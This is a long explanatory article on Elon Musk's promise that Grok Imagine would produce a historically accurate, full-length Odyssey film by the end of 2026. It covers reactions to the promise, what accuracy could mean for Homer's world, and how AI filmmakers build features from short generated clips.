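In June Musk had predicted that Grok Imagine would make "full movies", but he didn't name one. "Before this year ends", he wrote on X on 22 July, the generator "will make a full-length movie of The Odyssey", and the film would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". He did not define any of the five conditions in that sentence.

### The post and the Calypso clip

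Musk posted at about 10:40 p.m. on Tuesday, according to Raw Story's *'Low odds': Elon Musk's vow to make Grok 'Odyssey' immediately fact-checked* (2026). This is evidently US Eastern time, so in Europe it was already Wednesday 22 July, the date most reports use. Nolan's film had finished its opening weekend two days earlier. The technology site tbreak (2026) later counted 161,540 likes and 17,961 reposts. People may like a post because they agree with it, find it funny or admire its author, so these figures measure attention better than belief in the promise.

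A few hours before the promise, Musk answered "I'm down" to another user's suggestion that he give Mel Gibson $100 million to direct an *Odyssey* with "painstakingly historically accurate" ships, armour, weapons and casting. The actors would speak lines from the poem in Homeric Greek. Gibson had already made a film in ancient languages, *The Passion of the Christ* (2004), which is in Aramaic, Hebrew and Latin. Kolirin (2026) reported the exchange for CNN in *Elon Musk says his Grok Imagine AI platform will make ‘historically accurate’*. The suggestion is the closest there is to a specification of what Musk wanted, although somebody else wrote it and it was for a film with live actors.

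David Thompson, working as Heavy Pulp, made the three-minute clip that accompanied the promise. He had made the two Homeric trailers in June under the same name. According to The Free Press Journal, Musk was quoting Heavy Pulp's own post, which included a thread on how the clip was made. The clip was therefore not a company demonstration, though xAI had used Thompson's *Odyssey* trailer to advertise version 1.5 five weeks earlier, without giving him any title or role at the company. Press reports of the promise do not mention a payment. Grok Imagine produced at most 15 seconds of video at a time, so Thompson needed at least a dozen generated pieces to fill three minutes.

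Kolirin described a scene between Odysseus and the nymph Calypso. The Free Press Journal mentioned gold armour, a beach and a fleet at anchor, and Digital Camera World's *Elon Musk claims Grok AI will make "historically accurate" Odyssey film* (2026) listed the Sirens and the god Hermes. Hermes belongs in Calypso's story because he brings her the order to let Odysseus go. But if the beach is on Calypso's island, the fleet doesn't fit the story, since Odysseus arrives there alone after losing his last ship.

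Digital Camera World found other mistakes. Odysseus carries what looks like a medieval sword, some of the Greek helmets resemble those of Roman legionaries, and water runs across his back against the movement of the sea. In one close-up he seems to be wearing modern earplugs. Homer's sailors stop their ears with beeswax, but Odysseus leaves his own open and has the crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens. A knowledgeable person could catch most of these faults and correct them with a new request, so they are better evidence of how little anyone checked the clip than of what the generator could do.

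### The five conditions

Musk wrote that Grok Imagine "will make" the film. Read strictly, this means that a person would only type a request, and software would choose the story, the performances and the cuts. Nothing xAI offered in July came close to doing this. In June the company had introduced agents, programs that carry out a task on their own, and users could run several at once instead of waiting for each video to finish. This saved time, but a person still had to decide what the film should contain and which attempts to keep.

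On the most generous reading, Grok Imagine only has to generate the pictures, while people can write, direct and edit the film and take the voices and music from elsewhere. Musk probably meant something nearer to this. He attached the promise to an edited piece by a film-maker he had invited in June to make a full movie, and his company had named Thompson, not the software, as the maker of the *Odyssey* trailer. A reasonable test would allow any amount of human work but require every shot and every voice to come from Grok Imagine. This test became easier to meet on 31 July, when xAI added voice references and began to accept requests without a starting picture. For such requests, the software first makes a still with the company's image generator and then animates it.

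"Full-length" has several official meanings. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences counts a film of more than 40 minutes as a feature, and the British Film Institute also sets its threshold at 40. The traditional French threshold is 1,600 metres of 35mm film, or about 58 minutes. A generous judge could therefore accept 41 minutes, while a strict one would require a single work of the usual cinema length, 80 or 90 minutes. Musk wrote of "a full-length movie", so a series of short episodes would not meet the strict standard even if it totalled two hours. A generous judge might accept the series if it could be watched from beginning to end as one continuous story.

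Reporters already disagreed in July about what Musk meant by "historically accurate", a phrase that needs explaining when applied to a poem with gods and monsters. Ritman presumed that Musk was thinking of race, and observed that the cast of the Calypso clip was all white. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026) says he probably meant being faithful to Homer's descriptions and the ancient setting. A strict standard would require the makers to choose a period and be able to defend every ship, weapon and building with evidence from it, and a standard based on the Gibson proposal would require ancient Greek as well. A lenient standard would require only that nothing on the screen plainly belonged to another age, and the Calypso clip fails even that because of the earplugs.

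The phrase "true to the art of Homer" is even harder to define. As tbreak pointed out, fidelity to Homer and historical realism are different aims. A strict reading would require the film to keep the gods, the main episodes, the substance of the speeches and Homer's order of events, including the four books that Odysseus narrates himself. The film could not keep everything, because the poem takes more than ten hours to read aloud. A generous reading would require only recognisable characters and the main storyline, and Musk's choice of the word "art" instead of "text" allows that reading.

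But Nolan's film would pass the generous test too. In a post of 6 July, which had 1.8 million views when Kolirin reported it, Musk wrote that Nolan had "desecrated Homer and groveled on his knees" to satisfy the Oscar rules. His main evidence was the appearance of one character, Helen. If a single departure from Homer's descriptions desecrates the poem, Musk has to accept the strict reading for his own film. An Odysseus with plugged ears would then be a more serious offence than a Helen with dark skin, because the Siren episode depends on his hearing the song.

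The deadline is the easiest of the five to check. On a strict reading, the public must be able to watch the whole film by 31 December 2026. But Musk wrote "make", not "release", so a generous judge could accept a film finished by then but released in January. Quiroz-Gutierrez later described it as a promise to release the film by the end of the year, which is how most readers would have understood it. Part of a film, such as the seven minutes that appeared in October, satisfies neither reading.

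### What Musk did not announce

Musk named no writer, director, editor or actor. *Elon Musk says Grok will make a full-length 'Odyssey' film* (Mullick, 2026) notes that Musk gave no running time and did not explain how the characters would stay the same throughout. He did not say whether the film would have a commercial release or appear on an existing platform. He set no budget, and the only sum in the discussion that evening was the $100 million for Gibson. tbreak called the deadline "the most concrete part of the announcement".

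It is unclear whether anyone had started work. Tom's Guide reported that Grok "is working on" the film, but Musk had used the future tense. If production began the day after the post, the makers had 162 days. A 90-minute film would require about 33 seconds of finished material every day, or nine to ten shots at the pace of Thompson's June trailer. Conventional film-making can exceed that rate. Nolan shot a film of almost three hours in 91 days, which is just under two minutes of finished film a day. But he started with a script and a cast and crew of thousands, and he spent many more months on editing and effects.

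Tom's Guide listed what a feature needs besides convincing pictures: a coherent screenplay, believable dialogue, voice performances, music, editing and continuity between scenes. It also doubted that video models could keep characters and places consistent over thousands of shots. Its examples of the state of the art, Runway's Gen-3 and Luma's Dream Machine, were about two years old by then, so it somewhat understated how good short clips had become. Its objection about continuity was stronger, because version 1.5 of Grok Imagine did not yet accept reference images on 22 July.

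Musk had some reason for confidence. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Grok could not make videos in July 2025, and that users generated more than 1.245 billion with it in January 2026. Musk could also see that version 1.5 had better motion and sound than its predecessor, and he presumably knew that an update with reference images was close. Such progress makes each shot better and cheaper, but it helps much less with writing the script or judging whether 1,500 shots belong together.

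### The first reactions

Journalists most often quoted the reply of Scott Barber, a literature teacher, who repeated the words "historically accurate" and added, "There is a cyclops." A user called Carl Fungus Picks pointed out that Musk "did not say it was going to be good". On Bluesky, a rival of X, the film editor who posts as mtsw was disappointed that Musk did not plan to direct a film himself. The editor thought such a film could have gone wrong in endless interesting ways, whereas "AI slop" would be "bad in one overwhelmingly predictable way".

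According to tbreak, Nolan had used the same word before his film came out, arguing that younger audiences were "utterly rejecting" AI-generated "slop".

Another Bluesky user quoted by Raw Story told Musk that the *Odyssey* is "a warning about hubris". Book 9 supports this reading well. Odysseus has escaped from the Cyclops under a false name, but he cannot resist shouting his real one from the ship. The Cyclops can then curse him by name, and the Cyclops's father, the sea god Poseidon, keeps Odysseus from home for years.

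The most widely reported doubt came from Grok, Musk's own chatbot. When a user asked about the odds on the morning after the post, it answered "Low odds". It called short scenes "already impressive" but said a "coherent 90+ minutes with perfect continuity" would be technically very difficult. It also estimated that the film, if it appeared, would score between 80 and 88 on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that reports the percentage of critics who liked a film. Raw Story called the reply a fact-check, which gives it too much credit, because Grok was scoring a film that did not exist and nothing suggests that it had access to the company's plans. Its list of obstacles was sensible, but any informed person could have written it.

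Admirers are harder to name because the early reports quoted people who made fun of the promise, although the number of likes suggests that many others enjoyed or approved of it. Tom's Guide published the most open-minded comment by a journalist, advising caution about the schedule but saying that a watchable, coherent feature would be one of the biggest milestones AI video had reached. The reviewer at Digital Camera World was "willing to be proven wrong" but expected "sweaty waxworks".

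No prediction market on the film seems to have attracted notice, so there is no betting price to compare with Grok's answer. Anyone opening one would have had to settle questions that Musk left open, such as whether 45 minutes is long enough and who decides what is accurate.

### Musk's earlier deadlines

Musk was setting dates for ambitious projects long before he became interested in AI films. Four well-documented forecasts outside film had very different outcomes.

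| What Musk forecast | When he said it | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket | April 2011 | 2013 | The rocket flew successfully in February 2018 |
| A Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| A 100-megawatt battery for South Australia | March 2017 | Within 100 days of signing a contract | Tesla finished in about 60 days |
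| 5,000 Model 3 cars a week | Summer 2017 | End of 2017 | Tesla reached the rate in the last week of June 2018 |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show what percentage of Musk's forecasts come true. They are some evidence that his forecasts are not empty, since the Falcon Heavy flew and Tesla reached its promised production rate six months late. But lateness matters more for the *Odyssey* than it did for the rocket, because finishing by the end of 2026 is one of the five things Musk promised about the film. A customer with a heavy satellite could still use the Falcon Heavy in 2018, despite the delay.

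The self-driving trip is the closest parallel. Like the film, it was to be a single public demonstration, by the end of a year, of software that already worked well over short stretches. A car that drives perfectly for ten minutes may still need help several times in a journey of several days, and one intervention spoils the demonstration. At the end of 2025, eight years after the deadline, a private owner reported crossing the country from Los Angeles to South Carolina without taking over from the car, though he or she sat behind the wheel throughout. A film is easier in this respect, because its makers can discard a bad shot and generate another without endangering anyone.

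Tesla beat its deadline for the South Australian battery under conditions that the July promise lacks. Musk had offered the battery free if it was late, the contract fixed its size, and Tesla had installed about half of the equipment by the time the 100 days began. He offered no penalty or specification for the *Odyssey*, and he set the deadline before announcing even a director.

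## What "historically accurate" can mean for the Odyssey

Musk promised historical accuracy and fidelity to Homer in the same sentence, but a film-maker often has to choose between them. Ancient scholars dated the fall of Troy to what archaeologists now call the Late Bronze Age, most famously to 1184 BC. Whoever composed the *Odyssey* lived about five centuries later. A film can aim for the Greece of about 1200 BC, the Greece of about 700 BC, or what Homer wrote. Homer mixed details from both periods, so no film can fully meet all three standards.

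### Helmets, iron, funerals and chariots

In Book 10 of the *Iliad*, Odysseus goes on a night raid in a borrowed helmet, a leather cap with rows of boar's tusks on the outside. Archaeologists have found the remains of many such helmets in the graves of Mycenaeans, the Greeks of the Late Bronze Age. Craftsmen had stopped making them long before Homer. He presents this one as an heirloom and names its previous owners, starting with Odysseus's grandfather, who stole it. Earlier singers had probably passed down a memory of real helmets.

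In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus puts on a helmet with a horsehair crest to fight the suitors. A designer who gives him a boar's-tusk helmet there is using archaeology to correct Homer. A crest may also be accurate for the Bronze Age, although people online criticised Nolan's helmets for having one. Claire Lyons, the curator of antiquities at the Getty Villa in California, answered them in Migdol and Suaya's *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey* (2026). She cited a sealstone from Pylos, carved between 1630 and 1440 BC, on which a warrior seizes his opponent by the crest of his helmet.

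The blinding of the Cyclops, in Book 9, has the opposite problem. Homer compares the hiss of the giant's eye to that of a hot axe when a smith plunges it into cold water to strengthen the iron. This treatment hardens steel, but smiths hardened bronze by hammering it, and Bronze Age Greeks knew iron mainly as a rare and precious metal. Homer's warriors still fight with bronze weapons, so the comparison comes from the daily life of his audience. A director can leave out a simile, but the axes Odysseus shoots through in Book 21 are also iron, and the film needs those as props.

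Funerals are harder for a film to avoid. Odysseus burns the body of his crewman Elpenor on Circe's island, raises a mound and plants the man's oar on top. In Book 24 a ghost describes how the Greeks burned Achilles and put his bones in a golden jar. Mycenaeans usually buried their dead unburned, often with several generations of a family in one tomb. Some communities took up cremation towards the end of the Mycenaean period, and it became much more common in parts of Greece over the next few centuries. A film that burns Elpenor's body would follow Homer, but would show an unusual funeral for Greece in 1200 BC.

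The charging chariots in Thompson's June trailer are easier to defend as Bronze Age warfare than as a scene from the *Odyssey*. Mycenaean scribes on Crete recorded hundreds of chariots, and the Egyptians and Hittites fought with large numbers of them. In the *Iliad*, Homer's heroes mostly ride to the battlefield and get down to fight. Many scholars suspect that the poet knew chariots from races and processions and had to guess at their use in war. The *Odyssey* has no chariot battles. Telemachus travels by chariot from Pylos to Sparta in two days, and later declines a gift of horses because Ithaca is too rocky for them.

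Homer's population is a mixture too. In Book 19 Odysseus, pretending to be a Cretan, describes an island of 90 cities and several peoples, including Achaeans and Dorians. *Genetic history of the population of Crete* cites the passage as a description of the island's inhabitants, but the ancient Greeks believed that the Dorians had arrived after the Trojan War. In *Replaying Homer* (2026), the archaeologist Michael Shanks quotes the classicist Joel Christensen, who edited a guide to the poem, as saying that it "is filled with anachronisms".

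### What archaeologists know about Troy and the palaces

Troy was a real city. Its ruins form a mound at Hisarlik in north-western Turkey, where excavators have found nine main settlements, one on top of another. An earthquake probably damaged a wealthy walled city there around 1300 BC, and fire destroyed its successor around 1180 BC, perhaps in a war. The Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey, wrote of a city called Wilusa in their letters and treaties. Most specialists identify it with Ilios, Homer's other name for Troy. The Hittites also had dealings in the region with a power they called Ahhiyawa, probably a Mycenaean kingdom.

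Evidence of this kind makes fighting between Greeks and their neighbours around Troy quite likely, but it does not confirm Homer's war. The classicist Jackie Murray said in the University at Buffalo's *Nolan's Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer's* (2026) that Troy was devastated several times, and that archaeologists have no proof that Greeks caused the final devastation. She added that most archaeologists still consider the war more fiction than fact. In Nolan's film, Odysseus tells Penelope that Agamemnon really wants the trade routes. Tristan Hughes, an ancient history podcaster, welcomed the line in an interview with Den of Geek because ships bound for the Black Sea would have had to stop at a port like Troy. The motive is plausible, but no document from the period records it.

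Homer makes Agamemnon king of Mycenae and Nestor king of Pylos, and excavators have found large Mycenaean palaces at or near both places. Clerks there kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. They listed sheep, oil, bronze and rowers, and recorded offerings to Zeus and Poseidon. Homer's kings have no clerks, and their households are far simpler than the bureaucracies recorded on the tablets. A film set in a working Mycenaean palace would therefore need to show a kind of government that Homer seems not to have known about.

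Nobody has found evidence that Odysseus or Helen existed. Linear B tablets mention ordinary men named Achilles and Hector, which shows only that the names are old. Archaeologists do not agree that any site on Ithaca was Odysseus's palace. Later Greeks left offerings to him in a cave on the island and to Helen at a shrine near Sparta, so they believed in both, but most of these offerings date from at least four hundred years after the supposed date of the war. An archaeologist can tell a designer what a queen of Sparta might have drunk from, but not what Helen looked like.

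Scholars disagree even about how the Bronze Age ended, so a film-maker who wants to be accurate about 1200 BC has to choose between their accounts. Towards the end of Nolan's film, a character laments that "Our age of bronze is collapsing". Eric Cline, who wrote a bestseller about the collapse, called the line ridiculous in George Washington University's *Faculty Flicks* (2026), comparing it to someone in the Middle Ages announcing the Renaissance. But he also thought it was correct, because drought, famine, disease, earthquakes and invaders were bringing that world down. Shanks disputes the story of a collapse, arguing that many of the fires belong to long sequences of destruction and rebuilding, and that ordinary settlement and customs continued while elites changed.

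### White arms, ivory and dark skin

Much of the criticism of Nyong'o's casting is based on Homer's description of Helen as "white-armed". He calls her this only once in the *Odyssey*, in Book 22, and he uses the same word for Penelope's slaves. The word suggests that Homer linked beauty in women with pale skin, but it does not distinguish Helen from the slaves. Homer also did not describe her as blonde, though the January post claimed he did. About a century later, the poet Sappho called her *xanthē*, a word that covers yellow and light brown hair.

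Better evidence for a pale queen comes in Book 18, when Athena makes the sleeping Penelope taller, and whiter than freshly cut ivory. But this is a goddess's improvement on Penelope's ordinary looks, and nobody objected to the skin colour of Anne Hathaway, who plays her in Nolan's film.

The passages about men are more awkward for anyone who imagines Homer's Greeks as white. In Book 16, Athena restores Odysseus's good looks with a touch of her wand, and he becomes *melanchroiēs* again, literally "dark-skinned". In Book 19, Odysseus describes his favourite herald, Eurybates, as round-shouldered, woolly-haired and *melanochroos*, a word with the same meaning. *Racism and the Odyssey* (Bloch, 2023) compares how 14 English translators handled these descriptions. Twelve call Eurybates's skin or complexion dark or black, but only Anthony Verity does the same for Odysseus, with "dark complexion".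 Most of the others give Odysseus a tan or restored colour. Emily Wilson, for example, uses "tanned" for Odysseus and "black skin" for Eurybates.

Some commentators justify the difference in translation by pointing to Eurybates' woolly hair, which they take as a sign of African origin. Bloch answers that Homer describes Odysseus's own hair with a related word, and that Eurybates comes from Ithaca in the *Iliad*. His case that the translators were inconsistent is convincing. His argument that Odysseus was naturally dark is less convincing, because a man who has spent years at sea could also be regaining a tan. The idea is not modern, though, since the medieval scholar Eustathius also thought the colour was natural.

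Homer's colour words do not match English ones, which makes casting harder. *Melas*, the root of both words for dark skin, is one of the easier ones. It means black or very dark, and Homer also uses it for wine and blood. *Kyaneos*, his word for Odysseus's beard, can mean dark blue or simply dark. Elsewhere he calls Odysseus's hair *xanthos*, and one English commentator wondered how the same man could have both.

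The contrast between a white Penelope and a dark Odysseus reflects sex more than ancestry. Bloch explains that Greeks expected respectable women to stay indoors and men to exercise, farm and fight in the sun, so they associated pale skin with women and dark skin with men. A later treatise attributed to Aristotle describes both very dark and very pale skin as signs of cowardice. A director who feels bound to give Helen white arms should therefore also want a noticeably dark Odysseus, but few of those who complained about Nyong'o asked for one.

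Defenders of the casting cite Homer's Ethiopians, a people at the edge of the world whose name probably means "burnt-faced". Poseidon is away feasting with them when the *Odyssey* begins. Rosa Andújar, a specialist in Greek tragedy, pointed to their friendship with the gods in Ms. Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’ Reclaims the Diversity of the Ancient World* (2026) and said there was ancient precedent for someone like Nyong'o as the most beautiful woman in the world. In the fifth century BC, the historian Herodotus reported that the Ethiopians were said to be the tallest and most beautiful of all people. In Book 11, Odysseus ranks Memnon as the handsomest man he ever saw. Homer does not name Memnon's country, but Hesiod, a poet of about the same period, makes him king of the Ethiopians.

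These passages are good evidence that early Greeks could admire dark-skinned people. They do not show that Helen was dark-skinned, since Homer has her grow up in Greece. The text gives a reader some reason to picture her as pale but does not require it.

### What ancient DNA adds

Geneticists can estimate how Mycenaeans generally looked. At least three-quarters of their ancestry came from the first farmers of the Aegean and western Turkey, and most of the rest came from peoples further east and north. Present-day Greeks resemble them fairly closely.

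*Genetic affinities between the ancient Greek colony of Amvrakia and its metropolis* (Psonis, Tabakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes DNA sequenced from 26 people at three Greek sites. Only two lived in the Late Bronze Age, at Ammotopos, roughly 100 kilometres north of Ithaca. The researchers estimated each person's colouring from variants in the DNA. All 26 probably had brown eyes, and 23, including both from Ammotopos, most likely had "intermediate" skin, the middle of the model's five categories. The average probability for intermediate skin was 0.64, so the estimate for any one person is uncertain. Three people from later periods probably had darker skin, and none of the three was of African origin. Hair was usually dark brown where the DNA was good enough to estimate its colour.

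Psonis and colleagues warn against checking such results by looking at ancient art, because artists often idealised their subjects or used colour symbolically. In one mosaic from the colony, for example, white pebbles represent the skin of the god Eros.

Genetic evidence from the story's mainland kingdoms is still thin. *Ancient DNA reveals admixture history and endogamy in the prehistoric Aegean* added 102 people to the record, a fourfold increase, but 66 of them came from Crete. From what geneticists know so far, neither Nyong'o nor the fair-haired Diane Kruger of *Troy* looks like a typical Mycenaean. But a population average cannot rule out an unusual individual, and Homer presents Helen as unlike anyone else.

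### Classicists on Nolan's armour, ships and casting

Scholars who liked Nolan's casting were often unhappy with his costumes. Ilan Davidowitz's *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, published by the Classical Association of New England, made the most detailed complaint. Davidowitz based his standard on Mycenaean equipment, including the Dendra panoply, a suit of bronze armour that archaeologists found in Greece in 1960. He wanted plenty of bronze, some overlapping bone, large shields in the shape of a crescent or figure eight, and a heavy, impressive outline. He did not expect Damon to wear a copy of the panoply, since its high collar would hide his face. Nolan's Trojans, in white outfits with tiny shields, met almost none of these criteria.

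*Troy*, the film Musk prefers, did much better on the same test, with metal that looked hand-hammered and shields of the right shapes. By that measure, its armour is closer to Bronze Age armour than that in Nolan's film. The Dendra suit is about two centuries older than the traditional date of the Trojan War, so a purist could also object to Davidowitz's model.

Damon's own armour looks better by the standard of the poet's time. Greek Reporter (2025) judged from the trailer that it broadly resembled the armour of hoplites, the heavy infantry of the Archaic period, which began in the eighth century BC. Brouwers, in *A trip worth taking?*, instead saw generic fantasy, with "pseudo-Corinthian helmets" and a science-fiction Agamemnon. Nicole Budrovich, a curatorial assistant at the Getty Villa, accepted that Agamemnon's black armour was inaccurate but liked it because it made him frightening.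 She was also pleased to see cups like those from Mycenaean palaces, as Migdol and Suaya reported.

The ships are the clearest error. Nolan hired the *Draken Harald Hårfagre*, a modern reconstruction of a Viking longship, because he wanted a real vessel that could survive open water, according to Mental Floss. The design is about two thousand years too late for the Trojan War. Mental Floss suggests Odysseus should have had a penteconter, a galley about 90 feet long with fifty rowers. Homer gives some of the ships at Troy fifty rowers, but the best evidence for this type of ship comes from closer to his own time. Cline said the Viking boats made no sense, but Lyons thought the tall bow and stern were close enough to those of the merchant ships in Bronze Age art.

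Murray argued that the cast's faces would be "perfectly at home in the ancient and modern Mediterranean", and that earlier films had filled Homer's world with people who looked like Norsemen. The classicist Emily Hauser, speaking to Den of Geek, cited the Uluburun wreck to show that Greece was not isolated. The ship sank off Turkey in the fourteenth century BC carrying copper from Cyprus and tin from Uzbekistan. Its cargo is good evidence of long-distance trade, but it doesn't establish how many foreigners settled in Greece or what they looked like. Christensen called the film "very conservative" because its women of colour mainly play the wives of white men.

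Several scholars cared more about the plot. Daniel Mendelsohn, who published a translation of the *Odyssey* in 2025, had defended Nyong'o's casting but found that the film's Odysseus had "no cleverness, no humor, no wily charm", according to Italie (2026), in *Not Greek to them. Scholars question Christopher Nolan's 'The Odyssey'*. Nolan cut the trick in which Odysseus tells the Cyclops that his name is Nobody, so that when the blinded giant shouts that Nobody is hurting him, his neighbours go home. Hauser explained that the Greek contains a second joke, because one form of "nobody", *mē tis*, sounds like *mētis*, "cunning". Nolan also left out Penelope's test, in which she pretends that someone has moved their bed and Odysseus, who built it, reveals his identity by losing his temper. If accuracy means faithfulness to the text, these omissions are more serious than a Viking ship.

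Few classicists discussed Musk's July promise directly, but several rejected his wording. Six days after Musk's post, Murray replied that Nolan's *Odyssey* is not historically accurate "but neither was Homer's". A classicist quoted in Bowdoin College's *Overall, a Big Thumbs-up* (2026) doubted "the very idea" that the poem's fantastic parts could be historically accurate. John Bucher, a mythologist on the Getty's panel, found the casting controversy hilarious because each ancient bard sang the story differently and had no canon to follow. Bucher's point is true of the oral tradition, but it does not help much with Musk's promise, since Musk named Homer and most people take that to mean the poem we have.

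### A Cyclops and a checklist

Scott Barber replied to Musk, "There is a cyclops." The monsters mean the events can't be historical, but designers can still get the characters' clothes, tools and boats right or wrong. Davidowitz prefers the word "authenticity" for this, and asks whether objects look as if they could belong to the period and whether any changes have a purpose. His best example is Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings*, whose designers took great care over the armour and buildings of an invented world. Brouwers adds that Nolan invited judgment on historical accuracy by having his characters discuss the end of the Bronze Age.

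Homer uses ordinary details to make the Cyclops easier to believe in. The giant eats people, but he also milks his ewes in order, curdles half the milk and puts the curds in wicker baskets. Many in the audience made cheese and would have noticed a mistake. A film can use ordinary details for the same purpose.

A viewer could put these questions to any film of the *Odyssey*:

1. Can the makers say which century they are showing, or explain why they mix several?
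2. Do the weapons look like bronze, and do the helmets and shields suit the chosen period?
3. Are the ships open galleys with oars, a single mast and a square sail?
4. Do the houses, cups, clothes and funerals fit together, with nothing from Rome or the Middle Ages?
5. Do the gods intervene, as they do throughout Homer's poem?
6. Does Odysseus win by cunning, with the Nobody trick and the disguise, and does Penelope test him in return?
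7. Does Odysseus hear the Sirens' song?
8. Do the makers apply one rule to everyone's appearance, so that if Helen must have white arms, Odysseus must have dark skin?

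## How a feature-length film is made from short AI clips

Grok Imagine's limit of 15 seconds a clip is not unusual. Standard clips had grown to between 15 and 30 seconds by November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Anyone who wants a feature-length *Odyssey* therefore has to plan it shot by shot, generate the clips and edit them together. Several makers of AI films have published accounts of how they did this, but many of them are companies that sell the software, so their claims about ease and cost need more caution than their descriptions of the work.

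### Script and shot list

A language model can draft a script, but in most of these accounts a person wrote the story. The next job is to divide each scene into shots. *Echoes of the Sun* (Faure, 2026) describes a short film about a girl in a coma. Before writing any prompts, Faure and his co-director, Nguyen-Anh Nguyen, listed all 14 shots of the scene in which she wakes. The list starts with a wide view of the hospital room, then moves to rain on the window, spilled water, a moving finger, a faster heartbeat on the monitor and the girl's lips forming the word "dad". The list let Faure settle the camera height, the lighting and everyone's position once for the whole scene. Otherwise, a generator would choose them again for every clip.

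A longer film needs a database to keep track of its shots and pictures. Genvid's *From Screenplay to Screen* explains how the director Stephan Bugaj used the company's software on *The Seeker* to break the screenplay into shots and record which pictures belonged to which character and set. Genvid calls *The Seeker* a feature but says only that it runs more than 20 minutes, and the Academy's threshold for a feature is 40 minutes.

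In the shot list, the director also has to decide details that Homer leaves open. Before generating the blinding of the Cyclops, the director must specify where the fire is, which way the giant's head points and who holds the stake. The generator has no stored layout of the cave, so any detail missing from the prompt or reference images may change at the next cut.

### Reference images of people and places

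An image generator can produce the reference pictures, but a person has to choose among them and decide which features must never change. For each of his four characters, Faure generated contact sheets (grids of small pictures), picked out the details that had to stay the same and wrote them into every prompt. His heroine, for example, holds her sword in her right hand unless the shot specifies otherwise. If it appeared in the wrong hand, he had to generate the clip again.

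When a film uses real performers, their photographs can serve the same purpose. Adobe's *Sundance Dispatch* (2026) reports that the *MythOS* team built a "likeness card" for each actor, with the actor's consent, from full-body shots at different angles and close-ups of expressions. The generator then made the wide and over-the-shoulder shots, while the actors performed others in front of a green screen.

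Places also have to look consistent from clip to clip. Faure began every outdoor prompt with the same paragraph about his desert, which described the colour of the sand, the shape of the rocks and the thickness of the haze. Without it, the sky and the rock formations changed between clips.

Filmmakers then prepare a still picture for many of the shots. The director of *Apartment* wanted particular camera angles and drew them as storyboard sketches, which an image model turned into finished pictures, according to Google Cloud. The *Ancestra* team uploaded old family photographs and asked a language model to describe them in detail. Google's *Behind “ANCESTRA”* explains that these descriptions became prompts for stills, which the video model Veo then animated. This method, called image-to-video, is the one Thompson had to use for his *Odyssey* trailer in June.

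A team with its own researchers can go further and retrain the models. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes an animated short for which the researchers retrained Veo and an image model on a few of the production designer's paintings. The heroine's bun has to show in her outline whichever way she turns. Hair with a fixed shape couldn't do that, but the retrained model learned to change the shape as she turns, as an animator would.

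### Takes, selection and repair

With the stills and the prompt ready, the generator makes a clip in about a minute. Because each attempt starts from different random noise, filmmakers usually ask for several takes of the same shot. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports that prompts for the action film *Hell Grind* often ran to about 3,000 words. They specified the lens, camera and lighting, and told the model to obey gravity. Faure found that anything he did not describe as moving stayed still. A child in someone's arms looked stiff until Faure described the body as limp and heavy.

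Performances are hard to direct with text prompts. The makers of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* could not get comic timing from text, so their animators made rough versions of the movements and the model converted these into the finished style. Jenny Krakovsky had a similar problem with *Boss*, a feature she made in 30 days. Her generated singer's performance was flat, so she filmed herself leaping about her bedroom. Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI* (2026) lists human performance among the technology's biggest remaining gaps. That matters for the *Odyssey* because, in much of the second half, people talk while hiding what they feel.

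Published counts of takes vary greatly. The table combines the *Hell Grind* figures with those for two productions in invideo's *How many AI video clips do you need to generate* (2026).

| Production | Finished length | Clips generated | Clips per finished minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated episode | 3 minutes | 164 | 55 |
| Horror short | 90 seconds | About 400 | 267 |
| Opening part of *Hell Grind* | 25 minutes | 16,181 | 647 |

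The animated episode used 41 of its 164 clips, or one in four. *Hell Grind* needed 64 clips for each of the 253 shots in its opening part. Style may explain some of the gap, because viewers forgive flaws in a drawn figure more than in a realistic one. invideo also has a reason to make the work look easy, because it sells video generation. The work can be slow even with few takes. A production source for *On This Day… 1776*, a historical web series, said that each episode of a few minutes took "weeks", according to *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*.

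Someone has to watch all these clips and choose what to use. In one production, about five seconds of each 15-second clip reached the finished film on average, according to invideo. In the three-minute episode, more than 40% of the final shots combined the best parts of two or more takes, according to a separate invideo guide. A tired reviewer will miss mistakes. The Nightly's *Primordial Soup* describes a pamphlet in *On This Day… 1776* on which the word "AMERICA" turned into "AAMEREEDD" and then "AMERICO" within two seconds.

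The director also has to know when to stop generating new takes. Genvid's software shows how much a shot has cost so far, so Bugaj could decide whether to accept a take or pay for another. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that xAI's early partners told the company that good pictures were of little use if generation was too slow or expensive for repeated attempts.

A nearly good take can often be fixed. The *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* team built tools for changing one region of a shot. In one case, a researcher painted a rough mask where the heroine needed more hair, and Veo added a tuft that moved with the rest. The maker of the web series *The Chronicles of Bone* feeds a finished shot back into the generator and asks for a single change. This can slightly muffle the sound, so he keeps the audio from the earlier take, according to Magnific's *The Chronicles of Bone*. Some repairs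 are quicker without AI. Faure finished the lettering on a book cover in ordinary design software because he had an exact image in mind and prompts would only get close to it.

### Voices, music, editing and upscaling

Although Grok Imagine generates speech along with the picture, many makers of AI films produce the voices separately. Bugaj hired two actresses for the lead roles of *The Seeker* and generated the other voices. Faure used the speech program ElevenLabs for a father reading aloud, which was easier because a narrator's voice doesn't have to match any lip movements. *On This Day… 1776* has union actors' voices over generated faces, and The Nightly complained that the mouths did not quite fit the words. One solution is to record the line first and give the recording to a generator that can match the mouth movements to it.

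Music has to continue across cuts, so a filmmaker cannot just keep the music that came with each clip. Faure credits human composers, whereas Bugaj generated the whole score for *The Seeker* with AI. Either way, someone has to decide where the music starts and when a scene should be silent.

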